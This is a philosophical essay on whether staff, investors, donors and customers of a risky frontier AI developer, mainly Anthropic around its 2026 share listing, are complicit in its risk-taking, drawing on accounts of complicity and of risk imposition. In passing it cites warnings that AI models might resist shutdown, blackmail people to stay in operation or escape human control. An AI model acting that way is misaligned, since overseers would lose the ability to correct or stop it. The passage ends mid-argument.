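# Complicity and moral responsibility in supporting a risky frontier AI developer

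## Who supports AI developers they fear, and how?

Complicity is moral responsibility for one's own part in a wrong that someone else commits. Philosophers and lawyers mostly discuss it using examples such as lookouts, getaway drivers and people who sell weapons to murderers. In the past few years, people have also applied it to a more unusual case. A handful of companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) that some of their own staff and backers think could kill enormous numbers of people. These staff and backers keep helping, usually because they believe their company is safer than its rivals. Are they complicit in what the company does? If so, how responsible are they, and does anything excuse or justify their help? Answering these moral questions requires some facts about the companies, the danger and the kinds of help people give.

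A *frontier AI developer* is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, which can write, program, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes up most often in arguments about complicity because of its history. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI executives after disagreements at OpenAI over direction and safety. According to Mint, the company built its identity around safe and beneficial AI. This gave people who fear AI a reason to support Anthropic that fewer of them saw for supporting its competitors.

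### The feared catastrophe

People who worry about frontier AI mostly fear that humans could lose control of AI systems or use them to kill on a mass scale.

Engineers could lose control of these models because they train them on examples and feedback instead of writing their rules by hand, and so cannot be certain what aims a model will end up pursuing. Researchers call the problem of making AI behave as intended *alignment*, and nobody has solved it for systems much more powerful than today's. A badly aligned model can do limited harm if it only answers questions, but much more if it works for long stretches without supervision and has access to other people's computers. Such a model might also work against attempts to switch it off. With *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors, a flaw in one generation could pass into the next, and new models could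 arrive faster than anyone could test them.

People can misuse even an AI model that follows instructions. A model with enough biological knowledge to help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a pathogen, and the developer's safeguards would have to stop everyone who asked for that help.

Anthropic itself has acknowledged both dangers. In October 2026 it filed the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, quoted its warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to stay in operation. Anthropic also conceded that flaws passed on through self-improvement could be "difficult to detect or remediate", though AI systems cannot yet improve themselves in the full sense. It listed cyberattacks and the design of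 biological weapons as possible misuses, according to Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Companies going public routinely list everything that could go wrong, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and such warnings don't give probabilities. Still, Anthropic's list is unusually long. Mint, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, compared Anthropic's 93 pages of risks with the 38 in SpaceX's filing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

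Neither disaster has happened, but smaller incidents have. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of AI autonomy with unintended results. When Fortune covered Anthropic's share sale (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), it blamed rogue AI for attacks on bank accounts and airline tickets in one of its most-read headlines. Even if investigators confirmed this, outages are far less serious than mass death.

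The feared catastrophe has not happened, so people who support a frontier AI developer today may have helped to create a risk of it, but they have not helped to cause it. Creating a risk can be wrong even if no harm follows. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend does wrong even if the friend gets home safely. Some risks are justified, though. A surgeon may run a serious risk of killing a patient if the disease is more dangerous than the operation and the patient agrees. The risk from frontier AI falls on everyone, and hardly anyone has agreed to it. Supporters and critics also disagree about how large the risk is and whether it would be smaller if the supporters stayed away.

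### Supporters and what they give

Discussions of complicity separate the *principal*, who commits the main wrong, from those who help. Here the developer is the principal if it is doing wrong, which is a separate question. A *supporter* is anyone who gives a developer money, work, recruits, endorsement or praise without controlling it. A newly hired engineer and a pension fund with a few shares are therefore supporters, but a chief executive is not.

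Many supporters of AI developers think talk of catastrophe is overblown. They may be wrong, perhaps carelessly, but their support is easier to understand than that of people who take the danger seriously. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, has put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at ten per cent or more. Evan Hubinger, an alignment research lead at the company, gives a reason for such pessimism. According to *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, in The Rundown AI, he said in September 2026 that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment. He considers today's models low risk but worries about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and he remains at Anthropic and works on alignment.

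Some of the early money came from people with similar fears. *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, names three of Anthropic's early backers. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, Tallinn helped to create Skype, and Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed. One of the investors accepted in a reply that it was a real question whether the safety work he had funded made up for the AI development he had funded along with it. He complained of "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether an act's overall effect is good or bad.

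Money and labour are the obvious kinds of help, but developers also depend on things that cost the giver almost nothing.

| Kind of support | What the developer gains | A real example |
|---|---|---|
| Investing | Capital, especially valuable early on | Jaan Tallinn, who has long warned that AI could end humanity, invested in Anthropic in its early years |
| Grants | Money with no shares given in return | Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker worried about AI risk, pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit |
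| Working there | Skill and labour | Evan Hubinger does alignment research at Anthropic |
| Recommending jobs there | Recruits | 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, has recommended jobs at Anthropic |
| Public endorsement | Reputation and trust | Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's latest model as "clearly best", in an article that allows that the company might "kill everyone" |
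| Buying the product | Revenue, and proof of demand | Software firms pay Anthropic for models that write computer code |

These examples need separate treatment. An employee can leave next week, but a funder can't withdraw a grant that has been spent. Hubinger's work is meant to reduce the danger that worries him, unlike a software firm's subscription. Fear is also least likely to play a part for the customers in the last row, since most probably just want working code. Together, though, customers matter a great deal. Gulf News, in *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and attributed much of it to coding.

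Supporters usually argue that powerful AI is coming whatever any one person does, so the more careful company should be in the lead. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the staff's theory in much the same way. They believed that no rival would act as responsibly, so they had the best chance of working out how to build such systems safely.

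Critics reply that a careful company can stay at the frontier only by racing, and that its presence there makes the others go faster. They add that a reputation for caution attracts investors and recruits who would otherwise have stayed away, so people's concern for safety leads them to help fund and build the technology they fear.

The dispute is partly about how soon the same models would have appeared, and who would have controlled them, if Anthropic had never existed. Nobody can test this, but even agreement on the facts would not settle the dispute, because one can hold that a person should not help build something monstrous even if somebody worse would build it instead.

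### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Until late 2026, direct investment in Anthropic came mostly from wealthy individuals, venture capital firms and other companies. That changed on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. The initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, was the largest in history, overtaking SpaceX's that June. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares for ordinary investors.

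Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Nearly all of that money went to the company, and the rest went to its seven founders, who each sold about $280 million of shares. The banks that managed the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the offering to about $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. A private sale alongside the offering raised another $26 billion, according to *Anthropic shares close 17 per cent above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (The National, 2026).

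Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. That valued the company at about $1.27 trillion based on existing shares, or $1.75 trillion including shares that employees and others may still claim, so newspapers reported different figures. The price fell below $83 the following week, then recovered. On 3 December it reached a record $122.18, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the company's market value at roughly $1.63 trillion.

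The new shareholders have very little control over Anthropic, although they own a great deal of it. Before the listing, the company issued a single special share to an entity whose members are the seven founders. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes and no claim on profits, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can choose and dismiss most of the board. Members of the public who buy shares are therefore supporters, however many they buy, while the founders belong with the principal.

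On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees could overrule the trust by voting together. If so, no single engineer has control, but the roughly 5,300 employees collectively hold a power that outside investors lack, and it would be a stretch to call them, as a group, bystanders to the company's decisions.

The listing also drew public criticism. Departing staff who criticised AI companies in public had mostly targeted OpenAI, but now the target was Anthropic, the company with a reputation for care. On the eve of trading, scientists, executives and philosophers, including the complicity theorist Christopher Kutz, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which denies that Anthropic is a safe AI company. The National counted at least 80 signatories. One was the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He asked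 prospective investors to think twice before they risked "the lives of their loved ones". The Standard (2026) reported that protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on AI that can build new generations of itself.

Anthropic did not immediately answer the statement, but in September a spokesperson had claimed that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", City AM reported in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that the company's stronger finances only strengthened its "resolve to do the right thing". OpenAI postponed its own listing, which it had planned for 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, cited safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Investors had still valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in a private funding round that month, The Standard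 reported.

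## What makes a person complicit in someone else's wrong?

Christopher Kutz, one of the philosophers who signed the statement against Anthropic's listing, has argued since 2000 that a person can share responsibility for a wrong without making any difference to it. The legal philosopher John Gardner thought this was impossible. Their disagreement matters to supporters of AI developers, because most of them can plausibly say the company would have done much the same without them.

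Everyone in this debate agrees that a supporter can be complicit only if the principal does wrong. They disagree about whether the supporter's act must affect what the principal does, and whether she must want the wrong or only foresee it. Philosophers, lawyers and theologians have given four main answers.

### Helping to cause the wrong

On the simplest view, an accomplice is someone who helps to cause the principal's wrong. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, distinguished this from committing the wrong oneself. A man who pays a hitman to kill his enemy causes a death but doesn't kill anyone, because to kill, in Gardner's sense, is to cause a death other than through somebody else's killing. Likewise, nobody can commit torture or enslavement by getting another person to do it. Gardner concluded that principals and accomplices both change the world, but that accomplices do so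 through what principals do.

Besides hiring and persuading, Gardner counted some failures to stop a wrong as complicity, though he thought people usually do better to attend to their own conduct than to police everyone else's. He also counted help that the principal could have managed without. If a burglar breaks in with borrowed tools, the lender contributed to that burglary, even if the burglar would otherwise have used a brick. (Whether the lender can defend herself by pointing to the brick is the problem of replaceability, the extent to which someone or something else would have supplied the same help.) But the help must have some effect on the principal. If the burglar leaves the tools at home, lending them was only attempted complicity, much as a shot that misses is only attempted murder.

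Sanford Kadish, whose 1985 article *Complicity, Cause, and Blame* set off much of the later legal writing on the subject, required a looser link. He thought that a free choice breaks a chain of causes, so the lender doesn't cause a burglary that the burglar chose to commit. On his view, the law needs a separate doctrine of complicity because the ordinary rules about causing harm don't cover the lender. Her act must still be one that "could have contributed to the action of the principal" (quoted in Kutz 2007, *Causeless complicity*). Other lawyers want a firmer link. Dressler (1985), in *Reassessing the Theoretical Underpinnings of Accomplice Liability*, proposed that courts use a test of causation to decide how far to punish accomplices, and *The Contribution of Complicity* treats anyone who makes less than a significant contribution as not meaningfully involved in the crime.

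Kutz objects to all causal accounts because he thinks people can be accomplices even when their help had no effect. His example is Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. Larkin said he stood watch outside the store without telling them. The court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over and convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz thinks that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice, even though the burglars didn't know he was there and nothing he did affected them.

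A causal theorist could reply that a burglary with a lookout is a different event from a burglary without one, so Larkin did change something. Kutz answers that this reasoning would count too many things as contributions. Giving a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of his green one also makes the murder slightly different, but nobody would say that the shirt contributed to the killing.

Gardner's best reply is probably to accept the result and call Larkin's vigil an attempt. He seems to give up little by doing so, since "attempted complicity" describes Larkin's wrong fairly well. The case of Judge Tally, in Alabama in 1894, is harder for Gardner. Tally's brothers-in-law were hunting a man named Ross, and someone had telegraphed a warning to Ross. Tally wired the telegraph operator not to deliver it, and the brothers-in-law killed Ross. Nobody could show that Ross would have escaped if he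 had read the warning. The court held that it was enough that Tally had deprived him of a single chance of life.

We can say that Tally helped to cause the death if we count any lost chance as a contribution, but Kutz thinks this stretches the idea of a cause too far. Much of the support that AI developers get is closer to Tally's telegram than to the hitman's fee. An investor or a new recruit may make a dangerous outcome slightly more likely, but nobody will be able to show that the outcome depended on them.

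### Taking part in what a group does

Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) bases complicity on participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something that a group does. When one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, each purchase makes sense only in light of the shared plan. Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make".

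Kutz's standard example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which about 8,000 Allied airmen took part and some 25,000 people died. He regards the raids as inhumane and of no strategic value. Any single crew could truthfully have said that the city would have burned without them. If people are accountable only for the difference they make, perhaps no airman is accountable for any of the deaths. Kutz avoids this conclusion by treating the whole raid as something each airman did with the others. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, he writes that intentional participation meets the "threshold condition" for being accountable in some form, which leaves open how much blame follows. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a web essay on the book, would not accuse any one airman of homicide. It argues that the airmen nonetheless owed regret, remembrance and perhaps support for peace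 with Germany after the war, while someone who had stayed at home in Iowa did not.

In 2007 Kutz applied the idea to the American government lawyers who, after the September 2001 attacks, wrote memoranda that cleared the way for abusive interrogations. He thought many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to sign. Some memoranda may have been written after the interrogations they excused. Kutz still held that the lawyers were morally tainted by the torture they tried to provide cover for.

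Kutz must account for people who deny sharing the group's aim, as employees often do. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may dislike the mines, but Kutz thinks that continuing to work for the company is enough to show a participatory intention. He also imagines Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, whose university lab takes Defense Department money to develop technology with likely uses in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that the best explanation of her disclaimer is that she has already accepted her part in it.

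Pauer-Studer doubts that psychology can support this argument. Some people deceive themselves so thoroughly that they feel no strain between their work and their principles, and it would be odd if self-deception excused them. She proposes asking instead whether a person's account of her job is coherent, given the aims of the institution that makes it a job. Her test case is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings. Morgen could think of himself as upholding the law, but the law he upheld served the SS. A safety researcher at an AI company might face a similar challenge, though the comparison would be unfair to anyone who works for an institution with decent aims and one dangerous project.

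Kutz's Dresden example also may not show that we need participatory intentions to condemn the airmen. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a house, and either match alone would have burned it down. Neither made a difference to whether the house burned, but it would be strange to conclude that neither of them burned it. If a person can cause an outcome that would have happened without her, then the airmen were causes of the destruction, and a causal account can condemn them without appealing to participatory intentions. In a paper on soldiers who fight in unjust wars, Jensen (2020) makes the related complaint that the complicity account is meant to incriminate people without relying on causation but largely fails to do so.

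The most awkward objection to applying Kutz's account to donors and investors is that people can knowingly help a group without joining it. Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) describes a householder who gives money to a Boy Scout collecting for his troop's project. The householder has contributed to the project, but he hasn't joined the Scouts and isn't doing his part in anything. If he had known the project was vicious, we would surely want him to explain the donation, but an account that applied only to participants would not count him as complicit.

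### Complicity by degrees

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin set a low threshold for complicity and treat it as a matter of degree above that. On their account, a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong and knows, or is at fault for not knowing, both that she is contributing and that the other person's act is wrong. She need not want the wrong or join in it. Meeting this threshold means only that she has "a case to answer".

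Lepora and Goodin's best-known real example is the aid agencies that ran refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Some of the people who had organised the killing controlled the camps, and the food and medicine that kept refugees alive also sustained these organisers. The aid workers did not want this. Lepora and Goodin still consider them complicit, though helping may have been the right thing to do overall.

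Lepora and Goodin distinguish accomplices from two other groups. People who carry out a plan together are co-principals, even if they do different jobs, and the précis *On complicity and compromise* (2017) holds each of them fully responsible for the outcome. People who merely associate with a wrongdoer, or forgive him afterwards, may behave badly, but they are not complicit if they have no causal effect on the wrong. A potential effect is enough, however. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a web summary of the book, gives the example of a second assassin who waits in case the first one misses. He counts as a contributor because he would have been needed if the first had missed, and Larkin would count too if he had arrived in time.

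How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four things:

- how bad the principal's wrong is
- how far the accomplice is responsible for her own contribution, which takes in whether she acted freely and what she knew
- how large the contribution was, including how essential it was, how close to the wrong and how easily she could have reversed it
- how far she shares the principal's purpose

The first item measures how bad the wrong is, not how blameworthy the wrongdoer is. Lepora and Goodin show why this matters with a case in which Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress and Sam doesn't, so Sam deserves more blame. An accomplice can therefore be more blameworthy than the principal. If a junior engineer trains a dangerous model under heavy pressure, and a wealthy backer who was free to refuse pushes for it, the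 backer may deserve the most blame.

A common worry about accounts like this is that they count too many people as complicit, since nearly everyone who pays taxes or uses a bank knowingly contributes to somebody's wrong. Lepora and Goodin can answer that most such contributions are tiny, as is the blame for them, and that having a case to answer is no disgrace if one has a good answer. But this gives the word "complicit" much less force than it has in ordinary speech, where it is an accusation. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, stays closer to ordinary speech and holds that acting as an accomplice is always blameworthy. Gardner would settle at least some questions of justification before calling someone an accomplice. So when a critic calls an Anthropic investor complicit and the investor objects that her reasons were good, they may disagree only about when to use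 the word.

### The formula, with numbers

In their main statement of the formula, Lepora and Goodin say only that blameworthiness is a "function of" the four factors. They do not multiply or add them there. The web summary supplies the arithmetic:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is blameworthiness for complicity, RF is responsibility for the contribution, BF is the badness of the wrong, CF is the size of the contribution, and SP is shared purpose. The formula clearly matches the book in one respect: a person who bears no responsibility for her contribution, for example because someone held a gun to her head, scores zero whatever the other values are.

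Suppose an investor buys shares in a developer that is gambling with everyone's lives. She acts freely and knows what she is doing, so RF is 1. The wrong is very bad, so BF is 0.9. Her money helps a little, so CF is 0.2, and she dislikes the gamble, so SP is 0. With these invented scores, her complicity is (1 × 0.9 × 0.2) + (1 × 0) = 0.18.

Suppose an admirer has no money in the company and no influence on it, but shares its willingness to gamble. His RF is also 1 and his BF 0.9, but his CF is 0 and his SP is 0.5. He scores (1 × 0.9 × 0) + (1 × 0.5) = 0.5. By this formula, he is nearly three times as blameworthy as the woman who paid, even though he did nothing.

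This can't be right as a measure of complicity, and it isn't Lepora and Goodin's view. They don't count acts that could never have had any effect as complicity, and the web summary lists people with a contribution of zero as not complicit. The admirer may deserve criticism for what he hopes for, but that is criticism of his attitude. The sum is also flawed because BF appears only in its first half. Someone who half-shares a shoplifter's aims gets the same 0.5 as someone who half-shares a war criminal's, unless the SP score already includes how bad the aim is.

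One could repair the formula by setting the score to zero for people who contribute nothing and using RF × BF × (CF + SP) for everyone else. The investor's score stays at 0.18 and the admirer's drops to 0. But if the admirer then sends the company ten dollars, and we score that contribution at 0.001, his total jumps to about 0.45. One could instead use RF × BF × CF × (1 + SP), so that a shared purpose multiplies the contribution. Then the ten dollars give him a score of about 0.001, and his enthusiasm for the gamble hardly affects it. Neither result seems right to me as a general rule, and the list of factors gives us no way to choose between them.

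Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as a "decision heuristic". It works better as a checklist of four factors to consider than as a sum, because the arithmetic is more precise than anyone's judgements.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians have studied the same problem for centuries as "cooperation with evil". The usual definition goes back to Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth century. In formal cooperation, a person shares the wrongdoer's bad will, which is always a sin. In material cooperation, a person assists the wrongful act without sharing that will, which is sometimes permissible.

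The traditional example is a servant who holds the ladder while his master climbs through a window to seduce or rape a woman. The servant may want only to keep his job, and the question is whether that excuses him. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that such a servant did not sin mortally if he acted from fear of serious harm.

Theologians test material cooperation in stages. The help must not be wrong in itself. They then consider how close it is to the wrongful act. Cooperation is immediate if the helper joins in carrying out the act, and for grave wrongs theologians usually treat that as no better than formal cooperation. Otherwise it is mediate, and may be proximate, like driving a thief to the house, or remote, like having sold him the car. The helper also needs a proportionate reason, which must be stronger the graver the wrong, the closer the help, and the harder it would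 be for the wrongdoer to manage without it. The helper must also consider scandal, which in this tradition means leading others to think that the wrong is acceptable.

The Vatican applied these tests in December 2020, when its doctrinal office allowed Catholics to take Covid-19 vaccines developed with cell lines from fetuses aborted decades earlier. The office judged that recipients' cooperation in the abortions was remote and that the disease was a grave danger. It also said that taking the vaccine did not amount to approving of abortion.

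Critics have long complained that people can pass the test by describing their intentions favorably. Blaise Pascal mocked this in his *Provincial Letters* in 1656, where a Jesuit explains that servants may help their masters up to a window, but may hold the ladder only if they have been threatened more than usual. "Proportionate reason" is also vague enough that two honest people can weigh the same facts and reach opposite answers. The distinction is still useful because it separates the helper's intention from the size and closeness of her help, which the formula adds together. A helper who wants the wrong to happen may not help at all, even in a small way. If she doesn't want it, size and closeness matter, and she may have a good enough reason to help.

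### Purpose and knowledge in criminal law

Most criminal courts in the United States require that an accomplice intended to help the crime, not just that he knew about it. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, covers a person who helps "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence, although Lepora and Goodin note that its drafters regarded the choice between purpose and knowledge as very much open. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) describes the Californian case of Beeman, who told two burglars about the layout and contents of his sister-in-law's home, knowing what they planned. The trial judge told the jury that knowledge was enough. California's supreme court reversed the conviction because the jury should have been required to find that Beeman meant to help the burglary.

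English courts have required less. In *National Coal Board v Gamble*, a weighbridge operator let an overloaded lorry onto the road after the driver said he would take the risk. The court upheld the board's conviction for aiding the offence, though the board had nothing to gain from overloaded lorries. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court restated the rule as requiring an intention to assist or encourage, but kept the point that a helper need not want the crime to happen.

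Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, contains both a purpose standard and a knowledge standard. Someone who aids an individual's crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose need only know that the group intends to commit it.

None of this makes supporting an AI developer a crime, but Mellema argues in *Legal versus Moral Complicity* that moral complicity is usually broader than legal complicity. Lawmakers have reasons to be cautious that don't apply to moral judgement. One reason Kadish lists is that ordinary business would become very insecure if people had to worry about every crime their lawful dealings might assist.

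The legal debate shows that the choice between purpose and knowledge leaves out a supporter who fears a catastrophe. She doesn't want it or know that it will happen, but she thinks there is a serious risk of it and goes ahead anyway. Lawyers call this recklessness. Kadish imagines a bedridden employee who gives a career burglar the combination of his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch some papers he needs. The burglar later comes back and empties the safe. Kadish thinks the employee is less culpable than the burglar because he didn't intend to help with a burglary.

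But Kadish allows that recklessness could be enough when the principal's own crime is one of recklessness, since the helper and the principal are then at fault in the same way. That fits a risky AI developer fairly well. If the developer does wrong, it is presumably by taking an unjustified risk with other people's lives, and nobody supposes that it wants a catastrophe either. Kadish did not recommend that legislators adopt such a rule. He thought the real obstacle to it was an ethic of individualism, under which people are generally not responsible for what others do, and he found that ethic questionable.

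Whether a supporter can plead ignorance also depends on whether the wrong is the catastrophe or the gamble. She only suspects that she is contributing to a catastrophe, but if the wrong is the gamble and she already thinks it unjustified, she knows that she is contributing to a wrong.

### A worried donor

Suppose a donor gives an AI developer $1 million with no restrictions. She thinks AI could kill enormous numbers of people, and she gives because she considers this company the most careful and wants it to stay ahead of its rivals. The company spends the money on computing power to train its next model. Assume the company acts wrongly by training that model, because the risk is unjustified.

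Suppose a passenger pays a taxi driver to jump red lights so that she can catch a train. Even if she hopes that nobody gets hurt, it would be strange for her to deny any part in the dangerous driving, since that is what she paid for. The donor will likewise say that she never wanted the danger, but she does want the company to train the model quickly, and her main defence, that the careful company should be in front, depends on wanting this. So the reason she gives to justify her gift also makes it harder for her to claim that she is merely helping from outside.

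The donor can reply that the passenger gains by making the roads more dangerous, whereas she thinks she is making the world safer than it would otherwise be. If she is right, this may justify the gift, but it doesn't change what she intends the company to do. A donor who pays only for safety research is more like someone who pays for the taxi's brakes, provided the company doesn't respond by moving its own safety budget into training.

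| Account | Is the donor complicit? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (Gardner) | Yes, unless she has a good enough justification. Her money paid for part of the training. | If the company never used the money and it had no other effect, she only attempted to help. |
| Participatory intention (Kutz) | Probably yes. She gives in order to do her part in keeping the company ahead, whether or not it needed her money. | If she gave as an outsider with no stake in the company's project, like the householder and the Scout, she would not be a participant. |
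| Degrees (Lepora and Goodin) | Yes, but only slightly if her gift is a small part of the budget. With RF 1, BF 0.9, CF 0.05 and SP 0, the web summary's formula gives 0.045. | If she shared the company's willingness to gamble, her score would rise sharply. |
| Formal or material cooperation (Catholic) | It depends on her will. If wanting the training counts as wanting the wrong, she cooperates formally and no reason can justify it. If not, she cooperates materially and needs a proportionate reason. | If she paid only for safety research, her cooperation would more clearly be material, and more remote. |

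## Is the developer itself doing wrong?

In the example of the worried donor, we assumed that the company does wrong by training its next model. Many supporters would deny this, and if they are right, they are not complicit on the standard accounts. Suppose a woman drives a man to a bank and waits outside with the engine running while he withdraws his own savings. She isn't an accomplice to a robbery, because there wasn't one. If she thought he was robbing the bank, we may think badly of her for being willing to help, but she has no share in anyone else's wrong. Someone who supports a developer that is doing nothing wrong is in the same position.

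For supporters to be complicit now, the developer must also be doing something wrong already, since the catastrophe they fear hasn't happened. Critics usually accuse frontier developers of endangering everyone's life without consent. Philosophers have debated for decades when it is wrong to impose such risks, mostly using examples involving guns or household appliances.

### Risk without consent

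A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. Smith (2024) uses this case of "pure" risk, an idea he takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. Nobody is harmed, but the man has surely wronged his neighbour. Smith points out that no amount of fun could justify the act, that a bystander could use force to stop it, and that the state could punish the man for it.

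The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks the sleeping neighbour loses some autonomy, because exposing people to risk sets back their interest in having enough safe options. If someone lays a trap on one of the paths out of your village, you have one fewer safe path, even if you never walk that way. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* discusses this view. Other philosophers doubt that a mere risk can be a harm. Critics of AI developers don't need to settle this, because people can wrong us without harming us, for example by secretly reading our diaries and putting them back.

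But people can't have a right against every risk. If every tiny risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident could stop everyone else from driving through town. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman, 2006) examines a case of Thomson's in which Thomson turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that she ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove.

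Smith objects to the obvious remedy, which is to say that people have a right only against high risks. If a man picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, the chance that he kills the sleeper is one in 600,000, but Smith thinks he still may not pull the trigger. A threshold also gives strange results when many people share a risk. In a case Smith borrows from David McCarthy, a man can tip a toxic chemical into a pond, exposing one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand risk, or into a river, exposing a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. A threshold between those two figures implies that he wrongs his neighbour by using the pond but wrongs nobody by using the river, although he will probably poison somebody there.

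If the people who fear AI are roughly right, the risk is far above any plausible threshold for acceptable risk. Joe Carlsmith puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at ten per cent or more. His estimate covers AI as a whole, and a single model adds much less, so a developer could say that its own share falls below the threshold. That defence seems weak, because the man at the river could say much the same to each person downstream.

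A developer might also say that, unlike a man who plays Russian roulette on his neighbour, it doesn't want to hurt anyone. Smith replies by imagining that the man's toaster is broken and someone offers to make him toast if he plays one round. The man only wants breakfast, but Smith thinks that being willing to impose such a risk for a trivial reward is little better than wanting to impose it. The rewards of AI are not trivial, so the comparison doesn't condemn developers by itself, but they can't rely on their good intentions alone.

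Smith's own solution depends on how abnormal the harm would be, as well as how probable. Roughly, a toaster can burn down the house next door only if something unusual happens, such as a wiring fault, but a loaded revolver can kill without anything unusual happening. Powerful AI looks more like the revolver, because nobody knows how to make sure that a very capable model has the aims its makers wanted. If one turned out badly, we wouldn't need a freak accident to explain it.

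The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson allows people to impose risks on each other as part of a fair exchange. Drivers may endanger one another, for example, because the risk is mutual and they all gain from having cars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Hansson requires the exposure to belong to an "equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. Frontier AI doesn't obviously meet this condition. A farmer in Malawi would die in the same catastrophe as an AI company's founders, but he stands to gain far less if all goes well. AI might one day bring him better medicine, but so far nobody has guaranteed him a share of the gains, and he can't impose a comparable risk in return.

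A developer could not get consent from all eight billion people, so critics can't reasonably condemn it just for failing to do so. They have a better case if they object that it hasn't obtained any workable substitute, such as approval from governments that understand the danger and could refuse.

### Lowering the total risk

The best defence of a careful developer is that people would be in more danger without it. Anthropic's defenders sometimes illustrate this with numbers. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if Anthropic is the first to build AI that matches humans at nearly everything, and a 30 per cent chance if a rival is. Anthropic then seems to halve the danger by building it first.

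A case from Thomas Byrne's *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk* helps to show what is unusual about this defence. A gunslinger with four bullets and an eight-chambered revolver is determined to play one round of Russian roulette on Ben. Annie secretly swaps the gun for one with six chambers. Ben's chance of dying rises from a half to two thirds, but Annie hasn't made it any more likely that *she* will kill him.

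The careful developer does the reverse. Suppose Annie can't stop the game, but can take the gunslinger's place and use an eight-chamber revolver with one bullet. Ben's chance of dying falls from a half to an eighth, while the chance that Annie kills him rises from zero to an eighth. If these are the only options, Ben has good reason to want Annie to do it, and it would be odd for him to complain afterwards that she had wronged him. But Annie helps Ben only if the gunslinger then stops playing.

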